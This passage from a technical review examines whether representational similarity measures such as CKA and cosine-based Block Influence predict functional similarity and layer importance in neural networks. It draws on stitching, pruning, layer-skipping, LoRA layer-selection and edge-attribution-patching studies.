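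### What a guarantee would require

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) works out when similar representations imply similar function. For two representations $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ of an input $X$, the conditional mutual information $I(X; Z_2 \mid Z_1)$ measures how much $Z_2$ reveals about $X$ beyond what $Z_1$ already does. The representations are similar in the paper's strict sense if $I(X; Z_2 \mid Z_1)$ and $I(X; Z_1 \mid Z_2)$ are both zero, meaning that neither contains information about $X$ that the other lacks. Functional similarity on a task is defined the same way, with the correct answer $Y$ in place of $X$.

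The correct answer depends only on the input. If $Z_2$ adds nothing about the input, it can't add anything about the answer, so representational similarity implies functional similarity on every such task. Functional similarity doesn't imply representational similarity, because a task may need only a small part of the input. Two sentiment classifiers can hold the same information about whether a review is positive, while one also keeps the review's length and the other its topic.

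Without a further restriction, this definition would count almost any two layers as similar. A layer that never maps two inputs to the same vector keeps all the information about them, however badly it scrambles it. Almudévar and Ortega therefore count only usable information, meaning what a chosen family of predictors, such as linear maps, can extract. Two layers are then similar if a map from this family can reconstruct each of them from the other without error. For imperfect cases, they use the share of variance that the best map explains, in whichever direction is worse:

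$$S = \min\left(R^2_{1 \to 2},\; R^2_{2 \to 1}\right)$$

Expanding the family of allowed maps never lowers $S$ and can raise it. Networks A and B from the duplication example score 1 if all linear maps are allowed, but much less if only rotation and uniform scaling are allowed.

The guarantee applies only when $S = 1$. A CKA of 0.98 still allows an unrelated change with 2% of the state's variance, which is more than enough to encode the answer to a yes-or-no question.

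Nor does a CKA of 0.98 mean that a linear map explains 98% of the variance. In the earlier example with a thousand replaced features, CKA was 0.91, but a linear map from one layer to the other would explain only 9%. *Contravariance Theory* gives a bound on this error. With $r$ as the effective dimension of the layer to be predicted, we can write it as

$$1 - R^2 \le \sqrt{\frac{2q\,(1 - \text{CKA})}{r}}$$

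where $q$ is at most the number of inputs minus one. For 1,000 inputs and an effective dimension of 20, the right-hand side is 1.4 at a CKA of 0.98, so the bound guarantees nothing. CKA would have to reach about 0.9999 to guarantee that a linear map explains 90% of the variance. This is a worst case, and many real pairs of layers will do better.

If two layers have a linear CKA of exactly 1, one layer's representation of the sampled inputs is a rotated and rescaled copy of the other's, apart from a constant shift. The strict definition then holds for those inputs, but the layers may differ on other inputs.

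Almudévar and Ortega checked their theory on 58 image classifiers and 12,459 pairs of layers. They counted two layers as functionally similar if each could replace the other after a simple transformation and keep at least 95% of the accuracy. Nearly all pairs met this criterion as $S$ approached 1. Many pairs with a low $S$ also met it, as expected from the one-way argument. In fully connected networks, CKA agreed closely with the version of $S$ that allows only rotation and scaling ($R^2 = 0.937$). Almudévar and Ortega tested no transformers. They describe CKA as an empirical proxy for usable information, so their proof does not cover it.

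### How well do the scores track accuracy?

Ding and colleagues also measured how well similarity scores predict differences in accuracy. From each set of representations, they took the most accurate one as a reference. They then ranked the others by their distance from it and by their loss of accuracy, and correlated the two rankings. A measure that tracked accuracy perfectly would score 1. These are the results for BERT models:

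| What varied | Accuracy measured on | CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and pretraining seed | Matching questions to answers (probe) | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Layer and pretraining seed | Review sentiment (probe) | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Deleted components and pretraining seed | Review sentiment (probe) | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | HANS, a test of misleading sentence pairs | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
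| Pretraining and fine-tuning seed | Sentence pairs with antonyms | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seed | Sentence pairs with numbers | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

CKA did best when the set included layers at different depths. This is the easiest test, because both the distance from the best layer and the loss of accuracy tend to grow with depth. When the models differed only in their seeds, the correlations were much weaker for every measure. In the last two rows, they were too weak to be useful in practice.

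The HANS result is more encouraging than it may look, because Ding and colleagues computed the distances on ordinary sentence pairs. The measures therefore partly predicted how models would do on a kind of input that was not used to compute the distances.

The *ReSi* benchmark (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) extended such tests to 24 measures and 14 architectures for language, images and graphs. Two of its six tests correlate similarity with differences in accuracy or in individual predictions. Three check whether a measure can distinguish groups of models trained differently, for example with correct labels versus random ones. The sixth checks whether similarity falls as layers get farther apart. No measure performed best throughout. Averaged over all tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and 11th for graphs.

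Even in language, where it ranked first, CKA missed much of the difference in function between models. For BERT models fine-tuned on review sentiment and compared by their final CLS vectors, CKA had a correlation of −0.06 with differences in accuracy and 0.48 with differences in predicted probabilities. Accuracy is the cruder measure, since two classifiers can both be right 90% of the time but make mistakes on different reviews.

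CKA was also poor at separating BERT models that relied to different degrees on artificial shortcuts in the training data. It scored 0.38 on a scale where 1 is perfect separation, while three measures based on nearest neighbours scored 0.64. Apart from the test of layer order, the benchmark uses only the last layer before the output, so it provides little evidence about comparisons of middle layers.

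Shkolnikov (2026) found no relationship between the CKA of two image encoders and the difference in their probe accuracy. Linear probes used each encoder's frozen activations to predict how far each of five fingers was bent in photographs of hands. Across the 28 pairs of eight encoders, the rank correlation between CKA and the difference in probe accuracy was 0.03 ($p = 0.88$). SigLIP 2 and CLIP had a CKA of 0.41, but their probes explained similar shares of the variance, 55.9% and 55.1%. DINOv2 and DINOv3 had a CKA of 0.88, but their probes differed more, explaining 52.3% and 55.6%.

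These pairs show that encoders can do equally well on a task with dissimilar representations. The correlation of 0.03 is weaker evidence that CKA carries no information about function, because probe accuracy differed by at most 0.08 between any two of the eight encoders, which left little variation for CKA to predict. Shkolnikov also points out that the probes predict only five numbers from about a thousand coordinates, so many different representations could support the same accuracy. Two probes that explain the same share of the variance may also make different errors on the same hand.

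### Model stitching

Model stitching tests directly whether one model can use another's representation. It joins the first $l$ layers of model $f$ to the layers after layer $m$ of model $g$ through a simple map $T$:

$$h(x) = g_{>m}\big(T(f_{\le l}(x))\big)$$

The researcher freezes both models and trains only $T$, which is usually a linear map, then measures the accuracy or loss of the combined network. If this network performs as well as $g$, layer $l$ of $f$ contains the information that the later layers of $g$ require, in a form that a simple map can convert.

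The result of stitching two models can depend on which comes first. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) stitched together small language models whose MLPs used either GeLU, a common nonlinear function, or SoLU, one designed to make individual units easier to interpret. Feeding the SoLU model's activations into the GeLU model raised the loss more than the reverse. Brown and colleagues suggest that the GeLU models' representations may contain more information useful for predicting text. CKA can't reveal this asymmetry because it gives the same score in both directions. Almudévar and Ortega found that stitching was often asymmetric in image classifiers too, and they recommend testing both directions.

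Stitching can also overstate how similar two models are. In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026) joined the early layers of one image classifier to the later layers of another. The first had been trained on pictures that each contained a coloured pixel revealing the class, and it did little better than chance on pictures without the pixel. The second had been trained on ordinary pictures. Standard stitching still rated the two models' deep layers as highly similar, because the map only had to translate the first model's signal for "cat" into the second model's, regardless of what had produced that signal.

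Invariance-aware stitching changes the images used to train the map. For each training image, Athanasiadis and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted it until the first model's early layers represented it almost exactly like the original. They then trained the map to make the stitched network respond to this generated image as the second model does on its own. If the second model also responds to the generated image as it does to the original, the stitched network works on real images. Otherwise, the map learns from the wrong targets and the stitched network fails on real images.

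With this method, agreement between the pixel-reliant model and the ordinary one quickly fell to chance as the stitch was moved to deeper layers. Agreement fell less sharply between two ordinary classifiers with different random seeds. When Athanasiadis and colleagues instead trained the map to predict the original images' labels, the results resembled those of standard stitching. The generated images had therefore kept the information that the first model used.

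The method tests whether two models ignore the same differences between inputs, which standard stitching and ordinary CKA do not test. Athanasiadis and colleagues applied it only to image classifiers. Applying it to text would be harder because tokens are discrete, so an optimiser can't adjust them gradually as it can pixels.

### A difference in generalisation that CKA detected

Models fine-tuned from the same base model start with the same coordinates, so researchers can often stitch them together without a map. Brown and colleagues did this with BERT models that other researchers had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another. The 100 models differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning and had nearly identical accuracy on ordinary test data. But some models did much better than others on HANS, which contains pairs of sentences that share words without one implying the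 other. The weaker models had learned to treat shared words as a sign of implication.

Brown and colleagues took the ten best and the ten worst models on HANS and compared all 190 pairs, using only ordinary test data. The early layers were interchangeable. When more than about 75% of the layers came from the first model, combining a good generaliser with a poor one reduced accuracy considerably, while combining two models from the same group barely reduced it. CKA also distinguished the two groups in these late layers, but not in the early ones.

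This is good evidence for CKA because it detected a difference that accuracy on the same data did not show, and located it in the same layers as a functional test did.

Ding and colleagues used the same 100 models for their HANS test, in which CKA reached a correlation of only 0.46. This is compatible with Brown and colleagues' result. Ding and colleagues ranked all the models, which is harder than separating the extremes, and averaged over all 12 layers, including the early ones where CKA showed no difference. Brown and colleagues also knew in advance which models belonged to which group, and did not test whether CKA could be used to identify the groups without that information.

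A researcher can also stitch a base model to its fine-tuned version without a map. If CKA between the two models is 0.98 at layer 20, the researcher can feed the base model's state at that layer into the fine-tuned model's later layers and check whether the fine-tuned behaviour remains.

### Moving hidden states between language models

Separately trained language models don't share coordinates, but a simple map can sometimes make their representations interchangeable. *Plato's Key* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, Stanford, November 2026) tested this on factual recall. Given "The capital of Germany is", the recipient model would normally output "Berlin". The researchers took a donor model's hidden state at the word "France", transformed it, and substituted it for the recipient's hidden state at "Germany". The transfer succeeded if the recipient then output "Paris". This is a form of activation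 patching, which replaces an activation and measures the effect on the output.

The transformation consists of a rotation $R$, a single scaling factor $s$ and a shift between the two models' average states:

$$\hat z_B = \mu_B + sR(z_A - \mu_A)$$

Here $z_A$ is the donor's state and $\hat z_B$ is the state that replaces the recipient's. Cheng and colleagues computed the map directly from fewer than 5,000 facts that both models could recall, and tested it on facts about other subjects. The full set had 8,800 facts. The 20 pairs of models came from 12 base models with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters.

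The median success rate was 41% (range 34% to 46%). Using the recipient's own state at "France" succeeded in 55% of cases. That is a fairer upper bound than 100%, because changing a single state often isn't enough to change the answer. Controls such as random rotations never exceeded 2.2%.

Linear CKA ignores exactly the three changes that this map can make, so the result supports that choice. More flexible maps rarely worked better. Ridge regression, which can also stretch some directions more than others, was significantly better than the rotation in one pair and worse in 11. Part of its disadvantage came from the size of its predictions. After its predictions were rescaled, it was better in four pairs, worse in three and not significantly different in the other 13.

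The experiment covers one kind of behaviour at one position in the prompt. Cheng and colleagues also used a separate set of facts to choose the donor and recipient layers for which transfer worked best, so the success rates do not apply to arbitrary pairs of layers.

A rotation that used only 256 principal components of each model's states kept a median of 74% of the full rotation's success rate. The directions with the most variance therefore accounted for most of the success, but about a quarter of it depended on the remaining directions, to which CKA gives the least weight.

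## Can the similarity of a layer's input and output show which layers matter?

The similarity of a layer's input and output helps find candidates for removal, but it doesn't reliably measure how much a particular layer matters. Models pruned with it do much better than models with the same number of layers removed at random. Yet in three language models, a score based on this similarity had a correlation of only 0.15 to 0.46 with the accuracy lost by deleting a layer. Using it to choose which layers to fine-tune has so far worked little better than always choosing the middle ones.

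### Two versions of the score

If a layer's output is almost the same as its input, the model can perhaps do without the layer. *ShortGPT* made this idea into a score named Block Influence, which is one minus the average cosine similarity between a token's vector before and after layer $l$:

$$\text{BI}_l = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{h_{l-1}^\top h_l}{\|h_{l-1}\|\,\|h_l\|}\right]$$

A layer that leaves the direction of every vector unchanged has a score of 0. The CKA version replaces the cosine with a comparison of whole activation matrices, $R_{l-1}$ before the layer and $R_l$ after it:

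$$I_l = 1 - \text{CKA}(R_{l-1}, R_l)$$

The two versions can give very different results for the same layer. The table shows the formulas' results for five simple layers with mean-zero inputs.

| What the layer does | Block Influence | 1 − CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Makes every vector 50% longer | 0 | 0 |
| Adds one fixed vector to every input, perpendicular to the inputs and equally long | 0.29 | 0 |
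| Rotates every vector by 90 degrees | 1 | 0 |
| Adds an unrelated update as long as the input | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Adds an unrelated update 10% as long as the input | 0.005 | 0.01 |

A layer that rotated its input would completely disrupt the later layers, but the CKA version would give it the lowest possible score. Block Influence is therefore better for pruning. In pre-norm models, both scores tend to fall with depth as the residual stream grows.

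### Deleting the layers with the lowest scores

ShortGPT prunes a model in three steps:

1. Run a calibration set, which is a sample of text, through the model and record each token's vector before and after every layer.
2. Compute the Block Influence of each layer.
3. Delete the layers with the lowest scores, all at once, and feed each remaining layer the output of the one before it.

*Data-Free Pruning of Self-Attention Layers in LLMs* (Saikumar and Varghese, 2025) reports that ShortGPT removed 4 of Llama 13B's 40 layers with little effect on accuracy, but that removing more caused a significant drop.

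Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, remove a run of consecutive layers instead:

1. Choose the number of layers to delete, $n$.
2. For every possible starting layer, compute the similarity between the state that enters the run of $n$ layers and the state that leaves it.
3. Delete the run with the highest similarity.
4. Repair the model with a short round of QLoRA fine-tuning, which researchers call healing.

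With healing, some models performed only slightly worse with up to half their layers removed. As layers were removed from Llama 2-70B, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, stayed steady at first, while accuracy on GSM8K and HellaSwag fell immediately. Gromov and colleagues concluded that reasoning depends more on the deeper layers than recalling facts does.

Other researchers applied the cosine score to attention modules and MLPs separately. In many middle and late layers, attention changed the stream much less than the MLP did. Saikumar and Varghese found that the attention update in the first layer of Llama 13B was 1.4 times as long as the incoming vector. This ratio fell to about 0.3 in layers 5 to 16 and 0.08 in layer 40. When they removed up to 16 of the 40 attention modules, average accuracy on seven tasks stayed within 1.5 percentage points of the original. They chose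 the modules from the weights alone, so this result doesn't test the cosine score, but it confirms that a model can often do without small updates.

### The accuracy lost by deleting one layer

Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, tested how well the cosine score predicts the damage from deleting a layer. They deleted one layer at a time and measured

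$$\text{relevance}_l = 1 - \frac{\max(\text{accuracy without layer } l - r,\ 0)}{\max(\text{accuracy of the full model} - r,\ 0)}$$

where $r$ is the accuracy of random guessing. If guessing gives 25%, the full model 80% and the model without the layer 69%, the relevance is $1 - 44/55 = 0.2$. A negative value means that the model improves without the layer.

They compared this measure with the cosine score in Mistral, Pythia and OLMo on ten datasets covering web text, code, mathematics and multiple-choice questions. The correlation between the cosine score and the loss of accuracy was 0.46 in Pythia, 0.23 in Mistral and 0.15 in OLMo. These figures leave out the first two and last two layers, which are so clearly necessary that any method should keep them. Including them would probably have raised the correlations, but a practitioner only has to choose among the middle layers.

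Hinostroza and colleagues also report that the cosine score gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases. This figure makes the score look worse than it is, because being off by one position counts as an error and a random order of 28 layers would give a layer the wrong rank 96.4% of the time. The share of cases that they class as substantial errors, 53.6%, is more informative.

The cosine score failed most clearly on layer 16 of OLMo. The layer had a low score, but deleting it reduced accuracy by an average of 66% across the ten datasets. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, accuracy fell to the level of random guessing.

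The effect of deleting a layer also varied by task, while the cosine scores barely did. Deleting OLMo's layer 14 lowered its accuracy by about 41% on mathematics and 1% on code. Deleting Mistral's layer 23 raised its accuracy on mathematics by about 25% and lowered it on code by about 6%. A single importance score per layer can't represent such differences.

Part of the mismatch may arise because, for the multiple-choice tasks, the researchers computed cosines on prompts that listed all the options but measured accuracy by scoring each option separately. This difference in inputs is unlikely to explain a case as extreme as OLMo's layer 16.

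Even when researchers measure a layer's importance directly, the result depends on how they test the model. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) found that pruning early layers did the most damage when the test scored the likelihood the model assigned to given answers. When the model had to generate text, pruning middle and deep layers also caused serious damage.

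### Why a small update can matter

Hinostroza and colleagues prove that the layer with the lowest cosine score can be the one on which every answer depends. Their construction works with a stream of only three coordinates. The model answers "yes" if the first coordinate is larger than the second at the end, and "yes" is always correct. With normalisation left out and particular numbers filled in, it looks like this:

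| Layer | What it does | Stream afterwards | Block Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | | (0, 1, 0) | |
| 1 | Adds 100 to the third coordinate | (0, 1, 100) | 0.99 |
| 2 | Adds 1 to the first coordinate | (1, 1, 100) | 0.00005 |
| 3 | Multiplies the first coordinate by 101 and subtracts 100 from the third | (101, 1, 0) | 0.99 |

Without layer 2, layer 3 has nothing to amplify, so the stream ends at (0, 1, 0) and the answer changes to "no". Without layer 1, the stream ends at (101, 1, −100) and the answer is still "yes". Pruning by Block Influence would delete layer 2, the only layer the model can't do without, and keep layer 1, which has no effect on the answer.

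The proof extends this to any set of distinct inputs and any labels. It shows that such cases are possible, but not how common they are. Trained models could still meet both of the proof's conditions, because later layers can amplify a small change and a stream with thousands of coordinates can contain many that are irrelevant to a given task.

Deleting a layer also changes the length of the stream, which the cosine between the layer's input and output ignores. An update that points in the same direction as the stream lengthens it and leaves the cosine at exactly 1. Saikumar and Varghese's claim that the update must shrink to zero as the cosine approaches 1 is therefore not true in general.

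Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Prune & Comp*, found that every layer of Llama 2-7B and Llama 3-8B increased the size of the activations, with one early layer increasing it by more than 70%. Deleting a layer therefore makes the residual stream smaller, but normalisation keeps later updates in a pre-norm model about as large as before. If the deleted layer made the stream 10% larger, each later update has about 10% more weight relative to the stream after the deletion.

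They fix this by multiplying the stream by the missing factor at the point of deletion. They build this factor into the weights of the earlier layers, so the correction doesn't slow the pruned model. They also recompute the ranking after each deletion. The table gives Llama 3-8B's average perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, on three collections of text. The full model's average was 8.5.

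| How they chose the layers | 5 of 32 layers deleted | 7 of 32 layers deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Block Influence | 28.7 | 58.4 |
| Most similar run of consecutive layers | 27.6 | 2,839 |
| Smallest rise in perplexity when deleted | 15.5 | 18.2 |
| Block Influence, with rescaling and repeated ranking | 14.6 | 27.2 |

Rescaling and repeated ranking together halved the perplexity, so much of the damage from pruning with Block Influence was avoidable. Some of it came from how the researchers deleted the layers rather than from the loss of what those layers computed. This also complicates using deletion to measure a layer's importance, because the drop in accuracy reflects both the loss of the layer's contribution and the disruption of all later layers.

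### How good are the pruned models?

Hinostroza and colleagues also compared the cosine score with their accuracy-based score for choosing which layers to prune from Llama 3-8B. "One-shot" pruning ranks the layers once and deletes the lowest-ranked layers all at once. "Iterative" pruning deletes one layer, ranks the rest again, and repeats. The figures are average accuracies in percent on eight multiple-choice tests, on which the full model scored 70.0.

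| Share deleted | Calibration data and method | Cosine score | Accuracy-based score | Random layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Each test's own training data, one-shot | 59.9 | 60.6 | – |
| 25% | Each test's own training data, iterative | 59.5 | 67.5 | 37.5 |
| 25% | Mixture from all eight tests, iterative | 60.1 | 65.0 | – |
| 25% | Web text, iterative | 59.7 | 50.2 | – |
| 25% | Each test's own training data, iterative, then healing | 72.6 | 73.2 | 62.7 |
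| 50% | Each test's own training data, iterative, then healing | 53.6 | 60.9 | 46.9 |

In one-shot pruning, where the researchers deleted eight layers together, the two scores were almost equally good, so measuring the damage from each deletion separately gave little advantage. One likely reason is that layers can substitute for each other. If two layers do the same job, deleting either one may be harmless, so a ranking based on single deletions puts both near the bottom in importance, even though deleting both would badly damage the model.

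Iterative pruning corrects for this, and the accuracy-based score clearly did better there. In Mistral, for example, iterative pruning with this score kept 44% accuracy on a mathematics dataset, compared with 22% for one-shot pruning. The importance of the remaining layers changed as others were removed. Layer 17 became much more important once later layers were gone, and layer 31 became less important after layer 23 was deleted. Cosine scores changed little, and only in layers after the deleted one, because a deletion can't affect the input of earlier layers.

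The accuracy-based score needs suitable calibration data. Its average fell to 50.2% with web text, while the cosine score's average stayed near 60% regardless of the calibration set. A developer who doesn't know how people will use a model may therefore do better with the cosine score.

Hinostroza and colleagues describe random deletion followed by healing as competitive when only a quarter of the layers are removed, but in their results it does about ten points worse than deletion guided by either score. This gap is good evidence that the cosine score contains useful information. The larger gap without healing is less reliable evidence, because the models with random deletions scored only 44.7% on WinoGrande, where guessing would give 50%. The healed models can exceed the full model's 70% because healing trained them on each test's own training data.

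These results also weaken the conclusion that reasoning needs all the layers. When layers were deleted according to the accuracy-based score, Llama 3-8B kept more than 75% accuracy on HellaSwag with 22% of its layers removed. On GSM8K, it lost little accuracy with two layers removed. Some of the immediate decline that Gromov and colleagues observed therefore came from deleting the wrong layers.

The best ranking also depends on how researchers judge the pruned model. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, choosing layers by how much their removal raised perplexity gave the lowest perplexity without rescaling. In Hinostroza and colleagues' experiments, the same method gave an average accuracy of 54.9%, compared with 59.5% for the cosine score.

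### Skipping a layer for part of a text

Deleting a layer shows its total effect on the output, but not whether later layers use what it computed. Csordás, Manning and Potts devised a more specific test in 2025, which Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) describe in *From Words to Amino Acids*:

1. Choose a random position in the text.
2. Run the model normally and record the states.
3. Run it again, but skip one layer for all tokens up to that position.
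4. Measure how much the states of later layers change at the tokens *after* that position.

The later tokens go through every layer in both runs, so their states can change only if attention in later layers receives different inputs from the earlier tokens. A large change means that later computation depends on what the skipped layer added.

In the language models that Csordás and colleagues studied, layers' contributions dropped sharply around the middle of the network. Skipping a layer in the second half affected later computation much less than skipping one in the first half. They concluded that late layers mainly refine the prediction for the current token and produce few intermediate results that other layers reuse. That would help explain why removing the top four layers from Phang and colleagues' fine-tuned RoBERTa classifiers had little effect on performance.

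A layer can have a small effect in this test and still be necessary. No attention module comes after the last layer, so skipping that layer for earlier tokens can't change anything at later ones. Its effect in this test is always zero, even if it determines the next word. The other late layers also have few layers after them in which an effect could appear.

Siji and colleagues applied the test to protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences instead of words. They studied 26 models from seven families and placed a CKA heat map of the layers next to each map of skipping effects. Many of these models don't process a sequence from left to right, so they hid 15% of the amino acids, skipped a layer at some positions, and measured the effect at hidden positions where they hadn't skipped it.

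In most families, skipping late layers had little effect on later computation, and these layers were also highly similar to one another. In the largest ESM2 model (15 billion parameters), this was true of much of the second half of the network.

ESM3 is an exception, which makes it more useful for judging similarity scores. Its layers with the weakest effects were mainly early ones, and so were its most similar layers. In most models, the two measures could agree simply because both change with depth, even if they were otherwise unrelated. In ESM3 they still agreed, although the usual order was reversed. However, this agreement is between broad regions of two heat maps and doesn't show that CKA can rank individual layers.

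ESM3's early layers may still have a function. The model can process a protein's three-dimensional structure as well as its sequence. Over the first 60% of its layers, the vectors for the two kinds of input were very similar. Siji and colleagues suggest that the early layers bring both into a common form, which the later layers then use. Predictions of mutation effects, read out after each layer, hardly improved over the same 60% of layers but improved after that.

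### Choosing layers to train

The same score can also select layers for fine-tuning. In that case, researchers train the layers with the *highest* scores. *Layer-wise LoRA fine-tuning* uses the CKA version:

1. Run examples of the new task through the pretrained model, and keep one vector per example before and after every layer. Use the CLS token in encoders and the last token in GPT-style models.
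2. Compute $1 - \text{CKA}(R_{l-1}, R_l)$ for each layer.
3. Select the half of the layers with the highest scores, leaving out the first layer of encoders, for which CKA is undefined.
4. Add LoRA matrices to the selected layers and train only those.

The argument for this procedure is weaker than the argument for pruning, because the score describes the pretrained layer, while the benefit depends on what the layer can learn in further training. A layer that changes its input a lot may already do what the new task requires, and one that changes it very little may be able to learn something new.

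On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, DeBERTa averaged 88.23 with LoRA in half its layers and 88.50 with LoRA in all of them. For RoBERTa, the averages were 84.70 and 87.2. Much of RoBERTa's 2.5-point deficit came from one task, RTE, where the score fell from 86.6 to 74.5. Without RTE, the deficit is 1.2 points. The paper took its all-layer results from earlier publications, so differences in training may account for part of the gap. Doubling the LoRA rank in the selected layers restored the original number of trainable parameters but raised RoBERTa's average only to 84.79.

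The paper also tested an existing method that selects layers by Fisher information, which estimates from gradients how strongly a model's predictions depend on each parameter. This method requires some training steps before selecting layers. Its average score was 80.82 for DeBERTa, far below the CKA method's, but 84.16 for RoBERTa, only half a point below.

The more important comparison, made for RoBERTa, is with five fixed choices of six layers, which need no measurement. The CKA selection beat the first six by 2.5 points, a mixture of the first and last by 1.5, the last six by 1.3, every other layer by 0.4, and the middle six by 0.2. The paper doesn't report results for random selections. It also doesn't train the layers with the lowest scores, which would have been the most direct test of the method.

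For larger models, the paper compared the CKA selection with the middle half of the layers on two mathematics tests (GSM8K and MATH) and two coding tests (HumanEval and MBPP). These are the averages of the four scores:

| Model | LoRA in all layers | Half with the highest CKA-based scores | Middle half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 25.6 | 28.3 | 27.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 48.0 | 50.9 | 48.9 |
| Gemma-7B | 56.2 | 54.2 | 55.2 |

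In Llama and Mistral, training half the layers worked better than training all of them, however the researchers chose the half. The benefit therefore came mostly from training fewer layers, not from using CKA to choose them. The researchers repeated the comparison with PiSSA, a variant of LoRA that starts from the main components of the original weights. Across both methods, the CKA selection beat the middle layers in 13 of 24 comparisons, about what chance would give. Its largest win was on HumanEval with Mistral, where it scored 48.2 against 40.6.

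These results show that a model can learn a task well with half its layers frozen, but they provide little evidence that CKA identifies which half to train.

In reinforcement learning, a single layer may be enough. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Is One Layer Enough?*, trained one layer at a time and calculated how much of the gain from training the whole model it recovered:

$$\text{contribution}_l = \frac{\text{score after training only layer } l - \text{score before training}}{\text{score after training all layers} - \text{score before training}}$$

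If full training raises accuracy from 40% to 60% and training one layer raises it to 58%, that layer's contribution is 0.9. In seven Qwen models, training one of the best layers alone recovered most of the gain, and in some cases exceeded full training. The best layers were consistently in the middle of the stack, and layers near either end contributed much less. The rankings were also strongly correlated across training algorithms and across tasks, which included mathematics, programming and acting as an agent. If this holds beyond Qwen, selecting layers separately for each task, as the CKA method does, is largely unnecessary.

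The layers at the two ends of the network are the most damaging to delete in the models Hinostroza and colleagues studied, but among the least useful to train in those Zhang and colleagues studied, so no single score can rank layers correctly for both kinds of importance.

How much a layer's representations change during training is not a dependable guide to which layers matter either. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning reorganised the representations of Qwen2.5-1.5B most around layer 12, in the middle of the network, which is also where Zhang and colleagues found the best layers to train. But when Zhao and colleagues studied supervised fine-tuning, they found that the final layers changed most, even though training only middle layers worked better than training all of them in one OLMo 2 model.

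### A first ranking before a direct test

The main advantage of the cosine score is its speed. One pass over the calibration data scores every layer, whereas the accuracy-based method needs a separate pass for each candidate deletion. To delete a quarter of Llama 3-8B, Hinostroza and colleagues needed about 9 minutes on average with the cosine score and 4.6 hours with the accuracy-based score. They estimate that deleting half of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with their accuracy-based method would take between 1 and 8.5 days, depending on the dataset.

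A researcher could combine the two by using Block Influence to shortlist layers and then testing only those. Deleting 8 of 32 layers one at a time takes $32 + 31 + \dots + 25 = 228$ passes over the data if every remaining layer is tested at each step. With a shortlist of 12 layers, it takes $12 + 11 + \dots + 5 = 68$. Effective depth can't provide a shortlist because it is a single number for the whole model.

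The direct test should use data from the intended task. About 500 examples may be enough, since Hinostroza and colleagues' accuracy-based rankings changed little between 500 and 3,000. This test would have shown that OLMo's layer 16 was important before anyone deleted it. But a shortlist leaves out layers that make large changes the task doesn't need, such as layer 1 in the three-layer example, so the combined method would keep some layers the model doesn't need.

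## Are the components that fine-tuning changes most the ones that matter most?

Often they are not. In four language models fine-tuned on ordinary language tasks, representations changed most in the last layers, while the components that the models relied on were often concentrated elsewhere. But a fine-tuned model also relies on computations inherited from its base model, so this doesn't show that the changes were unimportant. To find the components responsible for the effect of fine-tuning, researchers have to copy activations or weights from one model to the other and measure how the behaviour changes.

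### Change and importance in the same four models

*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, from September 2026, addresses the question most directly. The researchers fully fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B on six datasets, two each for review sentiment, question answering and English-to-French translation. They measured change in three ways:

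- **Attention.** For each attention head, they compared how tokens distributed their attention before and after fine-tuning. They used KL divergence, which is 0 for identical probability distributions and grows as they differ.
- **Readable answers.** They applied the model's output layer directly to each layer's states and scored the resulting answers.
- **CKA.** They compared the token states of the base and fine-tuned models at every layer.

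CKA showed the usual pattern of larger changes in later layers, and the readable answers also changed mostly there. Attention changes varied by task and model. The average divergence was roughly 7 to 10 in Llama-3.2-1B but at most about 1 in Llama-2-7B.

To measure importance, the researchers used edge attribution patching (EAP), which treats the model as a graph. The nodes are the embedding, the attention heads, the MLPs and the output. An edge connects each node to every later node that reads its contribution to the residual stream. If we count each head's query, key and value inputs separately, GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges. EAP scores them as follows:

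1. Take an input $x$ and make a corrupted copy $x'$ without the information that the task needs. For sentiment, the researchers masked up to three revealing words. For question answering, they masked the answer in the passage, and for translation the whole English sentence.
2. Run the model on both and record how much each node's output differs.
3. Choose a measure of success, $\mathcal{L}$. Here it is the score (logit) of the correct answer minus that of the best wrong answer, added up over all tokens of a longer answer.
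4. Compute the gradient of $\mathcal{L}$ at each node's input, which shows how a small change there would affect success.
5. Multiply the change that node $u$ causes in the input of node $v$ by the gradient at $v$:

$$S_{u \to v} = \left|\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\langle \nabla_{a_v}\mathcal{L}(x),\ \Delta a_{v,x}\rangle\big]\right|$$

For example, if corrupting an MLP changes a later head's input by $(2, -1)$ and the gradient at that input is $(0.5, 0.1)$, the estimated effect is $2 \times 0.5 - 1 \times 0.1 = 0.9$. The method averages these estimates over inputs before taking the absolute value, so an edge that helps on half the inputs and hurts equally on the other half scores 0. It needs two forward passes and one backward pass per input, whereas patching every edge of GPT-2 Small would take over 32,000 runs.

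When the researchers kept only the 400 highest-scoring edges and set all others to zero, the models retained at least 90% of their performance. Because gradients are reliable only for small changes, the researchers also tested the ranking by actual patching. Replacing the values of these 400 edges with those from the corrupted input lowered performance by 79% to 86%, compared with 44% to 67% for 400 random edges.

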